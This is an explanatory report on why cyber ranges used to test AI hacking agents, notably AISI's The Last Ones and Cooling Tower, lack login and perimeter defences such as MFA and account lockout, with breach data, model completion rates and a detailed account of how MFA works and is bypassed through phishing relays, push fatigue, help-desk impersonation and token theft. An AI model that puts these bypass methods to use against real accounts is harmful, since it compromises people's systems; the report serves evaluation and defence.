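# Login and perimeter defences missing from the cyber ranges used to test AI attackers

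## How intruders get in, and which controls stand in the way

A cyber range is a simulated network of machines, accounts and planted weaknesses where people train or test attackers and defenders. Government institutes now run AI agents on ranges to find out how well they can hack. An AI agent is a language model that runs tools such as a command line or network scanner in a loop, pursuing a goal over many steps without a person choosing each one. Real organisations have defences that many ranges lack. Some guard logins, for instance by locking an account after too many wrong passwords. Others guard the perimeter, the points where someone on the internet can reach the organisation's systems. An agent that takes over a range without meeting any of these defences may do worse against a company that has them. How much worse depends on where in an intrusion each defence acts and where the test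 begins.

Ranges improve on an older test, the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the attacker connects to a vulnerable server and looks for a hidden string of text. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the ranges of the UK government's AI institute, Ghanem (2025) said that these challenges run almost entirely on Linux servers, that every machine can usually reach every other, and that hardly any include realistic monitoring. A range can have several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network, and goals other than finding a string.

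### One intrusion, from the internet inward

The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques by purpose. Its categories include reconnaissance (gathering information for planning), initial access (trying to get into the network), keeping a foothold, and gaining higher permissions. Five stages are enough for most uses: finding exposed systems, initial access, gathering credentials, moving between machines, and taking data.

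A break-in at a large US federal agency in July 2024 went through the first four. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, investigated it and published an account in September 2025. The intruders used a commercial tool that scans websites for flaws to find a public server running GeoServer, a program for sharing map data. On 11 July, they used a GeoServer flaw that had become public eleven days earlier to run their own commands on the server. Exploiting it required no login. To keep their access to internet-facing machines, they relied mainly on web shells, small scripts that accept commands over the web. On 24 July they entered a second GeoServer in the same way.

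The intruders mapped the internal network from the first server. They got most of their credentials by guessing passwords and also took over service accounts, which programs use rather than people. They moved to a web server and then to a database server, where the agency's security software flagged a file as suspected malware on 31 July. Staff contained the database server the next day, three weeks after the first entry. CISA describes no data theft.

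Thieves who reach the last stage may never touch the victim's own machines. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025. It describes attackers who stole keys and access tokens from suppliers of online software and used them to copy data in bulk from the suppliers' customers.

Intruders now get in most often through a software flaw, as they did at the federal agency. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, attributes 31% to exploited vulnerabilities, 16% to phishing (tricking someone into giving up a password or opening a malicious file) and 13% to misuse of credentials. Mandiant attributes 32% of intrusions to exploits, followed by voice phishing at 11%, with email phishing at only 6%. SecurityWeek gives Mandiant's figure for stolen credentials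 as 9%. Verizon pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, while Mandiant counts its own, so their agreement lends some support to the figure for exploits.

Login controls can do little about an entry that involves no login, but many intrusions involve credentials later on. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a commentary by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, puts the share of breaches with credential abuse anywhere in the chain at 39%, three times the share that began with it. Judging login controls only by the entry figures would therefore overlook most of the breaches in which they could act.

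### Where each control acts

Seven controls matter here, and several of them act at more than one stage.

| Control | What it does | Where on the path it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication (MFA) | It asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. | Initial access with a stolen or guessed password; later logins to other machines, consoles and data stores |
| Conditional access | It allows, challenges or refuses a login according to user, device, place and estimated risk. | Initial access to cloud accounts; later logins to cloud and internal applications |
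| Account lockout | It blocks login to an account for a time after a set number of failed attempts. | Password guessing, from outside or inside |
| Rate limit | It caps the requests that one address, account, key or device can make per unit of time. | Scanning, password guessing, bulk copying of data |
| Web application firewall (WAF) | It filters out requests to a web application that resemble attacks. | Scanning; initial access through a flaw in a public application |
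| IP reputation | It rates a network address by its past behaviour or type, so that a defender can block or challenge it. | Scanning, initial access, login attempts |
| Bot check | It tests whether a person or a program is sending the requests. | Scanning, login pages, bulk copying from websites |

Of the seven controls, MFA applies to the widest range of attack techniques. MITRE ATT&CK's *Multi-factor Authentication* (2019, last revised in 2025) recommends it against password guessing and credential stuffing (trying usernames and passwords leaked from one service on another). It also recommends MFA for remote desktop connections, the tools administrators use to install software across a company, cloud storage and code repositories. Intruders go after most of these once they are inside.

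*M365 ME-CA-E5 Mappings*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, rates Microsoft's conditional access as "partial" protection against the abuse of valid accounts. MITRE ATT&CK's *Account Use Policies* (2019) warns that too strict a lockout setting shuts out the real users of every account whose password an attacker tries to guess. MITRE ATT&CK's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* recommends WAFs to keep exploit traffic from reaching an application. *Microsoft Entra ID Excessive Account Lockouts Detected*, from the security-software company Elastic, suggests blocking malicious IP addresses at the firewall, at the identity provider (the service that checks logins) or in the conditional access rules.

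All of these are expert judgements about where a control could help. They contain no success rates.

In the federal break-in, MFA would not have stopped the entry, because the flaw let anyone run commands without logging in. A WAF filters traffic at that point, but CISA's account does not mention one, so the case does not show whether a WAF would have helped. The scan and the later exploit came from the same network address, so blocking that address after the scan would at least have forced the intruders to find another. That is a small obstacle for someone who rents cloud servers, as these intruders did in one instance. The intruders also guessed passwords inside the network, where lockout and MFA could both have hindered them. CISA's recommendations include phishing-resistant MFA for all privileged accounts and email services. This kind of MFA cryptographically ties the proof of login to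 the genuine site, so a fake site cannot pass it on.

Attackers also get around login controls through people and session data. Kutscher reports that some groups target company help desks to get past MFA, and others collect session tokens, the data a service issues after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again for each request.

### Starting outside and starting inside

A test can start the attacker outside or inside the network perimeter. An attacker that starts outside has an internet connection and perhaps the company's name. One that starts inside already has network access, typically from one machine or account.

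AISI, now the AI Security Institute, starts the attacker inside the network. When someone in Ghanem's audience asked about tricking users into giving up their credentials, he answered that the ranges "assume that you've just got initial access". He explained that there are many ways to get it, and that the institute wanted to know whether a model could then find its way around the network and build on that foothold. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, still describes attack chains that begin "at the point of initial network access".

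Starting an AI attacker inside the network is reasonable, because many real attackers start from access that somebody else obtained. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, an earlier compromise was the way in for 10% of all intrusions and 30% of ransomware operations, and the median time between the first entry and the hand-over to a second group was 22 seconds. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a CISA red team (staff who attack an organisation at its own request) that got in through a web shell left over from another firm's security test. The team went on to take over the whole domain, the system that manages the organisation's accounts and machines. An inside start is also efficient, since a run does not end at the first defence that blocks the attacker and the evaluators learn something about every later stage.

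But somebody had to cross the perimeter first, and the score leaves that step out. For an attacker who starts on the internet and has to get inside to reach its goal:

P(goal) = P(entry) × P(goal, given entry)

A range that starts the agent inside the network estimates only its chance of reaching the goal once it is in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent reaches its goal in 60% of runs from inside, and that it gets in from outside 50% of the time without a certain perimeter control and 5% of the time with it. Adding the control cuts the agent's chance of reaching the goal from outside from 30% to 3%, but its score on the range stays at 60% because every run starts past the perimeter.

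The multiplication gives a valid real-world estimate only if the foothold in the range resembles the one a real attacker would gain, and a control can change the kind of foothold as well as the odds of getting one. Where MFA makes stolen passwords useless, for example, a larger share of the remaining intruders will come in through flawed servers, and a web server with few privileges is a different starting point from an office worker's laptop.

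### Login controls on the inside

Login controls protect administrative consoles, cloud portals and internal applications as well as the perimeter, so an intruder who already controls much of the network may still have to get past a login page.

In one example, a CISA red team spent three months in 2022 attacking a large critical-infrastructure organisation, again by invitation (CISA, 2023). The team first targeted seven employees by email and, through two of them, gained access to two workstations. It then compromised the domain controller, the server that controls who may log in to what, and gained full control of every workstation connected to the organisation's device-management software. The organisation had asked the team to reach two sensitive business systems. At one, the team tried to log in with passwords from an employee's machine, but it was asked for an MFA passcode and got no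 further. It ran out of time before it could carry out its plan for the other.

One prompt thus stopped an attacker who controlled almost everything around it for the length of the exercise, although the team had possible workarounds that it had no time to try. An internal login control that the team met earlier had done less to stop it. The team found a valid username and password for the device-management software and tried them on the supplier's website, which redirected the team to the organisation's single sign-on page, where it could not continue. It then took control of the workstations by another route through the same software.

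When a range starts the attacker inside the network, only some of the seven controls could affect its scores. Builders could change the scores by adding MFA, conditional access and lockout to internal systems, or rate limits to internal services, but not by adding a WAF in front of the public website or a reputation check on addresses arriving from the internet.

### Endpoint detection and human defenders

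AISI says that its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts. These gaps are distinct from the missing login and perimeter controls, which allow or refuse each request as it arrives, whether or not anyone is watching. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on each machine that looks for suspicious activity and raises alerts, and staff can also use it to contain the machine. Active defenders are the people who read the alerts, investigate and remove the intruder, and much of what EDR achieves depends on them.

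The federal break-in shows that EDR depends on people noticing its alerts. The agency's EDR detected one of the intruders' tools on the first server on 15 July, four days after the entry, but nobody noticed the alert. More than two weeks later, the same EDR product raised the alerts that ended the intrusion. The web server had no endpoint protection. In the 2022 exercise, the organisation never detected the red team, even when the team was trying to provoke a response, although CISA judged the organisation's security to be mature. The MFA prompt still worked, even though nobody had detected the team. According to Kutscher, VPN gateways and routers, which espionage groups seek out, typically lack EDR.

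The lack of monitoring is a separate omission from the lack of login controls, and not necessarily a lesser one. Ghanem said that a model's ability to avoid being caught is probably the first thing he would want to check. If an experiment added MFA and a team of defenders to a range together, researchers could not tell which had lowered the score. Separating the two takes some care because login controls also produce alerts. For example, MITRE ATT&CK advises defenders to watch for repeated failed MFA codes.

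### What a measurement would have to hold fixed

By how much does an attacker's success fall when one control goes in and everything else stays the same? For a control c,

effect of c = P(goal, c off) − P(goal, c on)

with the same agent, tools, budget, number of attempts, network, starting position and other defences on both sides. Researchers call an experiment of this form an ablation. The starting position belongs on the list because the same control can have a large effect from outside and none from inside. Coverage, the share of accounts or applications on which the control is in force, has to be stated as well: MFA on one console and MFA on every account are different treatments.

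Breach statistics don't measure how many breaches a control would prevent. Verizon's 13% for credential abuse is the share of breaches in which attackers got in that way, given the defences their victims had. Perfect MFA would not necessarily have prevented 13% of the breaches, because some of those attackers would have turned to an unpatched server instead, and MFA would also have stopped some intruders who came in by other routes and needed a password later. The number of attempts matters just as much, because some controls only make each attempt slower or more expensive, while others require something the attacker does not have.

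## What published cyber ranges include and omit

Many recent claims about AI attackers rest on two ranges that AISI runs, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate network segments). The agent has to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that reuses data from AISI's runs, describes a 32-step path grouped into nine milestones. Along the way the agent scouts the network, exploits flaws, steals credentials, moves between machines and reverse-engineers software (works out how a program functions without its source code). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. Cooling Tower covers operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment.

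In both ranges, the agent starts inside the network and can use up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

### Completion rates on AISI's ranges

No model had finished either range before April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but got stuck in the ordinary office IT section of Cooling Tower. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model had finished both ranges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's May post reports three completions.

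The latest figures are for Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed it jointly with AISI in July and compared it with the most cyber-capable US models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 finished the range once in ten attempts. AISI's *Blog* lists no newer post devoted to completions of either range.

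| Model | The Last Ones, completed attempts | The Last Ones, average steps of 32 | Cooling Tower, completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Not given | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | Not given |
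| Most cyber-capable US models, July 2026 | Not given | 28.5 | Not given |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could therefore be luck, although the newer version's three completions of Cooling Tower point to a real improvement. An experiment that adds one security control to a range would likewise need many more than ten attempts to detect anything but a large effect.

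### The defences AISI names as missing

AISI says its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tooling and alert penalties, but it doesn't specifically mention MFA, account lockout, rate limits or WAFs. It introduces defenders and tooling with "such as", so these are only examples of what is missing. "Defensive tooling" might include a WAF or refer only to monitoring software such as EDR. AISI also calls the simulated networks "undefended", which makes elaborate login controls unlikely, but a network without monitoring could still lock an account after several wrong passwords.

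Because the agents start inside the network, controls on traffic arriving from the internet cannot affect their scores. The completed runs show that no control in either range blocks every route to the goal. If The Last Ones has an MFA prompt, the agent can either avoid it or satisfy it. It remains unclear whether account lockout or internal rate limits slow the agents down.

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once the model has network access, but AISI cannot say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

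In his February 2025 talk, Ghanem said that a good range needs realistic defensive tools so that evaluators can measure whether the agent triggers them. In July 2026, AISI still listed such tools as missing. It plans hardened ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response, all of which detect intruders or respond to them. AISI does not mention MFA, lockout or WAFs in its plans, so the new ranges could be much better defended and still leave the effect of login controls unmeasured.

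### Ranges with some defences

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a public benchmark that has more defences than AISI's ranges and starts the agent outside the network. One part contains 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities, and the agent receives only the application's address. One of the applications is GeoServer, which intruders used to enter the US federal agency in 2024.

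The other part contains eight simulated company networks with 156 internal hosts, 113 of which are decoys that lie on no attack path. Liu and colleagues call this part "post-exploitation", a term for what an intruder does after gaining a foothold. However, the agent receives only the addresses of the machines it can reach from outside, and it must break into one of them before going further.

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did best on both parts. Averaged over three attempts, it solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. It solved 28.2% and 43.9% at least once in three attempts. The network score covers entry as well as the later stages, so it is not comparable with a completion rate on The Last Ones. The limits on each run also differ. Liu and colleagues stopped the agent after 500 steps or two hours.

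Some of the networks have antivirus software or honeypots, which are fake services meant to expose intruders. One has an EDR-like program that quarantines suspicious files and terminates malicious activity. In selected networks, an AI agent acts as a defender and reacts to repeated failed logins and noisy scans. This agent is the closest thing to a lockout or rate limit, but Liu and colleagues do not specify how it responds.

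They mention no MFA, account lockout, rate limit, WAF, IP reputation or bot check. (PACEbench, another benchmark, puts WAFs in front of some targets.) Some logins on the attack paths evidently accept a password alone. In one network, the intended path begins at a login with weak credentials and later uses a recovered password to open a code repository. In another, GPT-5.5 found an administrator's credentials in a database and used them to enter a website's administration panel. An MFA prompt at any of these logins would have blocked the path as designed. Weak credentials also account for six of the 110 web vulnerabilities.

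A rate limit or bot check might have lowered the web scores. The agents failed mainly because they did not find the vulnerable pages. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 which pages were vulnerable, its average score doubled to 32.1%. Searching a website for hidden pages usually takes many requests, which rate limits and bot checks are designed to restrict.

The defences that the benchmark does include did not completely stop the agents. When antivirus software removed a web shell, agents changed it and quickly regained their foothold. The agents also repeatedly triggered honeypots, which could have given them away in a real company. Liu and colleagues did not compare the same network with its defences on and off, so it is unknown how much those defences hindered the agents.

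A commercial security product had a much larger effect in another lab. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) extended Game of Active Directory, a deliberately vulnerable practice network built around Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and machines. Their version had seven Windows machines and one Linux machine, protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, which includes EDR. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated penetration-testing product made by Horizon3.ai, where Prinos and Brush work. The language models in this experiment were defenders and chose Defender's settings.

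In early trials, Defender isolated machines, contained user accounts and stopped NodeZero's attempts to steal credentials and move between hosts. NodeZero achieved almost nothing in several consecutive runs. These trials overstate how strongly Defender would respond to a new intruder, because alerts from earlier runs had already raised the machines' risk ratings.

NodeZero ran from a machine on the same virtual network, so it also started inside. Prinos and Brush do not give an account lockout policy in their description of the lab. Anyone who uses the lab to study password guessing would need to check and report that setting, because the number of wrong passwords allowed can make the same eight machines an easy or a hard target.

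### Tests for the developers

Developers also have outside firms test their models on private material. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular describes tests it ran with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, which uses real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular also ran GPT-6 Astra on longer attack scenarios.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes those scenarios. They contain login portals, monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, and simulated employees whose caution about security varies with their role. Irregular says the environments have realistic "security controls" but does not list them. Outsiders cannot check whether the login portals require a second factor, because Irregular keeps the scenarios private to prevent models from learning the answers in training.

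### The controls, range by range

"Not stated" in the table means that the published description doesn't specify whether the range has the control. The entries for AISI's two ranges are based on AISI's posts about test results.

| Range | Where the attacker starts | MFA | Account lockout | Rate limits | WAF | IP or bot checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Inside, with network access | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
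| Cooling Tower | Inside, with network access | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AgentCyberRange, web applications | Outside, with the application's address | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AgentCyberRange, company networks | Outside, with the addresses of entry points | Not stated; some logins accept a password alone | Not stated; in some networks a simulated defender reacts to failed logins | Not stated; in some networks a simulated defender reacts to noisy scans | Not stated | Not stated |
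| Game of Active Directory, as Prinos and Brush set it up | Inside, on the same virtual network | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| CyScenarioBench | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of these descriptions mentions conditional access either. Readers cannot tell from any of the published scores how an agent would fare against a company with MFA on every account.

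### Why designers leave the controls out

A range needs at least one route that leads to the goal. SpecterOps, which designed and built ranges for AISI, advertises "known completion paths" on its sales page *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*. With a known path, evaluators can award credit for each step and compare an agent's progress with a human expert's. TechInformed notes that the steps of The Last Ones are largely sequential. If a designer put an MFA prompt that no agent could pass at step 5, every agent would stop there and the remaining 27 steps would yield no information. The designer could add a way around the prompt, but then the score would depend heavily on whether the agent found it.

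Evaluators also want every run to start from the same state, but some defences carry information over from one run to the next. Once their early trials were over, Prinos and Brush had to clear old alerts and release isolated machines after each experiment. They had to release contained user accounts by hand because Microsoft offered no automated way. Account lockout and IP reputation would cause similar trouble because both depend on past behaviour. Restoring the machines from a saved copy would undo a lockout stored on them, but it would not change a reputation score kept by an outside company.

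Many forms of MFA need a person to approve a prompt on a phone or read out a code, and an attacker may try to trick that person into doing so. Ghanem said that AISI did not evaluate attacks on users inside the network. In a range without users, nobody can approve a prompt by mistake, so this kind of MFA would look stronger than it is in a real company. Designers might be able to fill this gap with simulated employees like those in CyScenarioBench, but the result would then depend on how often those employees were tricked.

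Cloud services are also difficult to include in a range. Ghanem explained that AISI runs its networks as virtual machines on its own servers, which gives it close control over the operating systems and the connections between them. Conditional access is usually part of an identity service that a cloud company runs, and range designers cannot install their own copy. Each test network would need its own account with the provider, probably with paid licences, and the provider could change the service between runs. This is a plausible reason for leaving conditional access out, but it is unconfirmed, as none of the designers discussed here cites licences as a reason.

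Labour is also scarce because, according to Ghanem, the people who could build realistic company networks are busy defending real ones. Many existing ranges teach humans about a single weakness and limit what the player can do, so they poorly imitate an open-ended attack.

An organisation that already runs the controls can avoid some of this work. AISI had several models look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own platform, where engineers test changes. The copy has exactly the same detection systems and defences as the live platform, and every model found something worth patching. But the exercise lacks some of a range's advantages, because nobody had laid out a 32-step path for scoring the models.

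### Removing obstacles on purpose

Some of the omissions may be deliberate, because AISI wants to find out what a model can do and obstacles can hide that. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests under "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet. In the July assessment with CAISI, the evaluators disabled the US models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

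Those safeguards restrict the attacking model, whereas MFA and WAFs protect the target, but the same reasoning can apply to both. A government that wants early warning of dangerous skills needs to know what an agent could do once it is past the login page. Leaving the range unchanged also lets evaluators compare old and new models.

This is a good reason to run permissive ranges, but their scores are not estimates of success against a typical company. The scores are also not an upper limit on what the models can do, because AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond its budget of 100 million tokens. A completion rate can therefore understate a model's skill and still overstate its chances against an organisation with good login controls.

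The argument for leaving defences out also weakens as models get closer to completing the attack path. The most capable US models average 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, so the range can measure little further progress. AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would stop being hard enough to tell the strongest models apart.

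## Multi-factor authentication

CISA's red team could not log in to a sensitive business system in 2022 because it had passwords but no MFA passcode. The second proof of identity can also be a prompt sent to the user's phone or a passkey, which is a cryptographic key that the user's device holds for one particular site. How well MFA works depends heavily on which of these an attacker needs.

### From the password to the second proof

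A service that uses text-message codes first checks the password, then generates a short random code and texts it to the phone number on the account. The user types the code into the login page. This shows that the person logging in has the code, but they may not be the account's owner. A thief can trick the owner into revealing the code, or persuade the phone company to hand over control of the phone number. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) notes that texted codes can stay valid for hours or even days, so the thief may have plenty of time.

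An authenticator app generates the code on the phone itself. During set-up, the service and the app store the same secret key. From then on, each can calculate

code = f(secret key, current time)

without contacting the other. The user copies the code from the app, and the service compares it with its own result. Taking over the phone number gains an attacker nothing, because the code never crosses the phone network, and the app replaces it every 30 to 60 seconds.

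The app cannot detect which website the user is visiting, though, so a fake login page can collect the password and the code and relay them to the genuine site before the code expires. Texted codes can be stolen the same way. Attackers don't need to build the fake pages themselves. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* describes a group that sells phishing kits called Tycoon2FA, which imitate companies' sign-in pages, and leases out the infrastructure to run them.

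After accepting the user's password, a service that uses push prompts sends a request to an app on the user's phone. The phone may show what kind of device is trying to log in and roughly where it is, and the user taps to approve or refuse. An attacker who has the password can trigger one prompt after another until the user approves one by mistake or out of annoyance. Fake login pages can also defeat push prompts, because a user who believes they are logging in expects a prompt.

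A passkey works differently. When the user registers, their device creates a pair of keys for the site's domain name (the part of the web address that identifies the site). The service stores the public key, and the user's device or password manager keeps the private key. At each login the service sends a new random number, called a challenge. The browser adds the domain of the page the user is on, the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device calculates

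signature = Sign(private key; challenge, domain)

The service uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the domain is its own.

Suppose the user lands on a fake page that relays a challenge from the genuine site. The browser fills in the domain, so the fake page cannot substitute the genuine one. The device finds no passkey for the fake domain and signs nothing. Even if it did sign, the signature would cover the fake domain, and the genuine site would reject it. The attacker could not change the domain afterwards, because any change would invalidate the signature and making a new one requires the private key. A signature from an earlier login to the genuine site would also fail, because it covers an old challenge.

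Many services accept a passkey without a password, because it already combines something the user has (the device) with a fingerprint or PIN. Security keys, small hardware devices that plug into a computer or connect wirelessly, use the same kind of signature. Either can still fail if malware controls the user's device. They can also fail if the account accepts a weaker method, because an attacker who cannot forge the signature may request a code by text message instead.

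### Resets, genuine logins and old protocols

People lose phones and leave security keys at home. Doerfler and colleagues studied users who had switched on two-factor authentication and were logging in from a familiar device or network. These users passed only 67% to 82% of requests for a second proof of identity, depending on the method. Nearly all who tried to answer succeeded, so most failures came from users who skipped the request or gave up.

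Organisations need a way to let people back in when they lose access to their second factor, and attackers can use it too. Kutscher reports that some groups target company help desks. If a caller convincingly poses as an employee with a new phone, the help desk may remove the employee's old second factor and register the caller's.

An attacker can also impersonate the help desk. In May, Microsoft (2026) described an intruder it calls Storm-2949, who probably started password resets for chosen employees and then persuaded them to approve the MFA prompts, for example by posing as IT support. After a reset, the intruder could replace the employee's phone on the account with their own, so that MFA locked the employee out. The victims included IT staff and senior leaders.

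A passkey's domain check does not help if the user approves the attacker's access on the genuine site. The @IT article *「MFAだけでは防げない」* ("MFA alone can't prevent it", 2026) describes EvilTokens, a criminal service that works this way. Users complete Microsoft's real login, including MFA, and unknowingly give the attacker a token that opens their account. The service began operating in February 2026 and compromised more than 340 organisations in five weeks.

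Attackers can also bypass multi-factor authentication through older protocols. Some older methods of fetching or sending email can transmit only a username and password. If a server still accepts them, a stolen password is enough to log in, even if the account has a passkey for web logins.

### Microsoft's measurement

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimated how often attackers took over organisations' accounts with and without MFA. The accounts were on Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's login service for organisations (now called Entra ID), and all had come under review for suspicious activity between 22 April and 22 September 2022. If such an account had MFA, the service had automatically asked for the second proof. Specialists later checked the logs for a sample of sessions to decide whether someone had broken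 in.

Reviewing every suspicious login would have cost too much, so Meyer and colleagues estimated the total with the benchmark-multiplier method. Epidemiologists use it to count things that people underreport, such as drug use. It starts from an exact count in one group, the benchmark, and scales it up by the share of the population that the benchmark represents:

estimated total = confirmed cases in the benchmark / share represented by the benchmark

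Meyer and colleagues estimated that share from random samples of accounts, corrected the result for a small statistical bias and ran 1,000 simulations to get confidence intervals.

| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised accounts confirmed by the specialists | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Share represented by the benchmark (95% confidence interval) | 2.20% to 3.01% | 0.18% to 0.26% |
| Estimated compromised accounts in the population | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
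| Estimated share of accounts compromised | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

They then calculated the reduction in risk, using the same formula as for the effectiveness of a vaccine:

1 − 0.0079% / 1.0071% = 99.22%

The abstract also reports that over 99.99% of accounts with MFA remained secure during those five months. About 99% of accounts without MFA did too, so the 99.22% figure is more informative because it compares the two groups.

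In a second analysis, Meyer and colleagues examined 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords over the 30 days before each leak came to light. An attacker had definitely tried the password on 7,861 accounts that had MFA. MFA stopped 98.56% of these attacks, all but about 113. The failure rate was 1.66% for text messages and about 40% lower for Microsoft's authenticator app, at 0.99% for codes and 0.97% for prompts.

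### How far to trust the 99%

Random error matters little, because the reduction in risk would still be about 98.9% even if both shares in the table were at the least favourable ends of their confidence intervals. Bias is a bigger worry, since all six authors worked for Microsoft, which sells the login service and makes the authenticator app, and outsiders cannot repeat the review without Microsoft's logs.

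Organisations that require MFA probably also take other precautions, such as blocking logins from unknown devices, which would make MFA look more effective in the comparison than it is. The comparison could also understate MFA's effect, because many organisations give MFA to administrators first, and attackers try harder to get into administrators' accounts. Meyer and colleagues do not adjust for either bias.

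The analysis of leaked passwords avoids much of this problem because it covers only accounts where an attacker had a password and used it. It has no comparison group, but most of those correct passwords would presumably have worked without MFA. Of the two figures, 98.56% is the better estimate of how often MFA stops an attacker who has a valid password.

Both analyses could miss some successful attacks. An attacker who relays a code appears in the logs as a user who passed MFA, and there may be nothing suspicious about the login. If reviewers missed these cases more often than plain password theft, the study overstates how well MFA works.

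The mix of attacks probably matters most. The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks* quotes a 2025 Microsoft finding that more than 97% of identity attacks are password attacks. According to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*, these are password spraying (trying a few common passwords against many accounts) and brute-force guessing. The mix in 2022 was probably similar. An attacker trying passwords on thousands of accounts has little reason to spend an hour deceiving one account's owner.

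Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) states that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks, but this figure depends on the same mix of attacks. If 97% are password guesses and MFA stops all of them, it could fail against a third of the remaining 3%, which are more elaborate, and still block 99% overall.

### Google's results by type of attacker

Doerfler and colleagues, from New York University and Google, studied more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts between February and May 2018 and grouped the attackers by method. Bots tried leaked or guessed passwords, phishers used passwords they had tricked people into giving up, and targeted attackers pursued particular individuals. When a login looked suspicious, Google asked for a second proof of identity, even if the user had never set up MFA. The table gives the share of these requests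 that the attackers did not pass, with 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| Second proof | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | 100% (±1) | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
| Authenticator code | 100% (±3) | 94% (±7) | Too few cases |
| Prompt on the phone | 100% (±1) | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Two attempts, both stopped |

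Codes sent by text message stopped every bot in the sample but failed to stop targeted attackers about a quarter of the time. Prompts did better against both phishers and targeted attackers. Doerfler and colleagues think this is because a prompt, unlike a texted code, shows the device and location of the person logging in, which can alert the user. They also suggest that some attackers took over phone numbers.

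Other kinds of extra questions gave much less protection. Asking where the user had last logged in stopped only 10% of phishers, probably because they had already asked victims for it on the fake pages.

The perfect score for security keys comes from very few cases, so its margins of error are wide. A better reason to trust the keys is that a fake site cannot use the signatures they produce.

Some of these figures overstate the protection. The bots may only have been checking whether passwords worked, not trying to answer the next prompt. An attacker who skipped one kind of proof to try another also counts as stopped, and phishers skipped 45% of the prompts. The data are more than eight years old, and Doerfler and colleagues warn that attackers' abilities change.

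Meyer and colleagues' 98.56% for leaked passwords falls between Google's results for bots and those for targeted attackers, as one would expect if Meyer's sample contained many opportunists and a few determined attackers. Such an average is therefore a poor forecast for an organisation that somebody has chosen to attack.

The mix of entry methods may be shifting. The *2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2026) covers the year to June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), phishing was the way in for 23% of the intrusions that Microsoft's incident responders investigated, up from 7% a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* adds that other social engineering (manipulation of people) fell from 15% to 7%, so some of the rise in phishing may reflect a change in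 how Microsoft sorted its cases. If the two categories do not overlap, their combined share rose from 22% to 30%, an increase of 8 percentage points, compared with 16 for phishing alone.

### What changes with an AI agent

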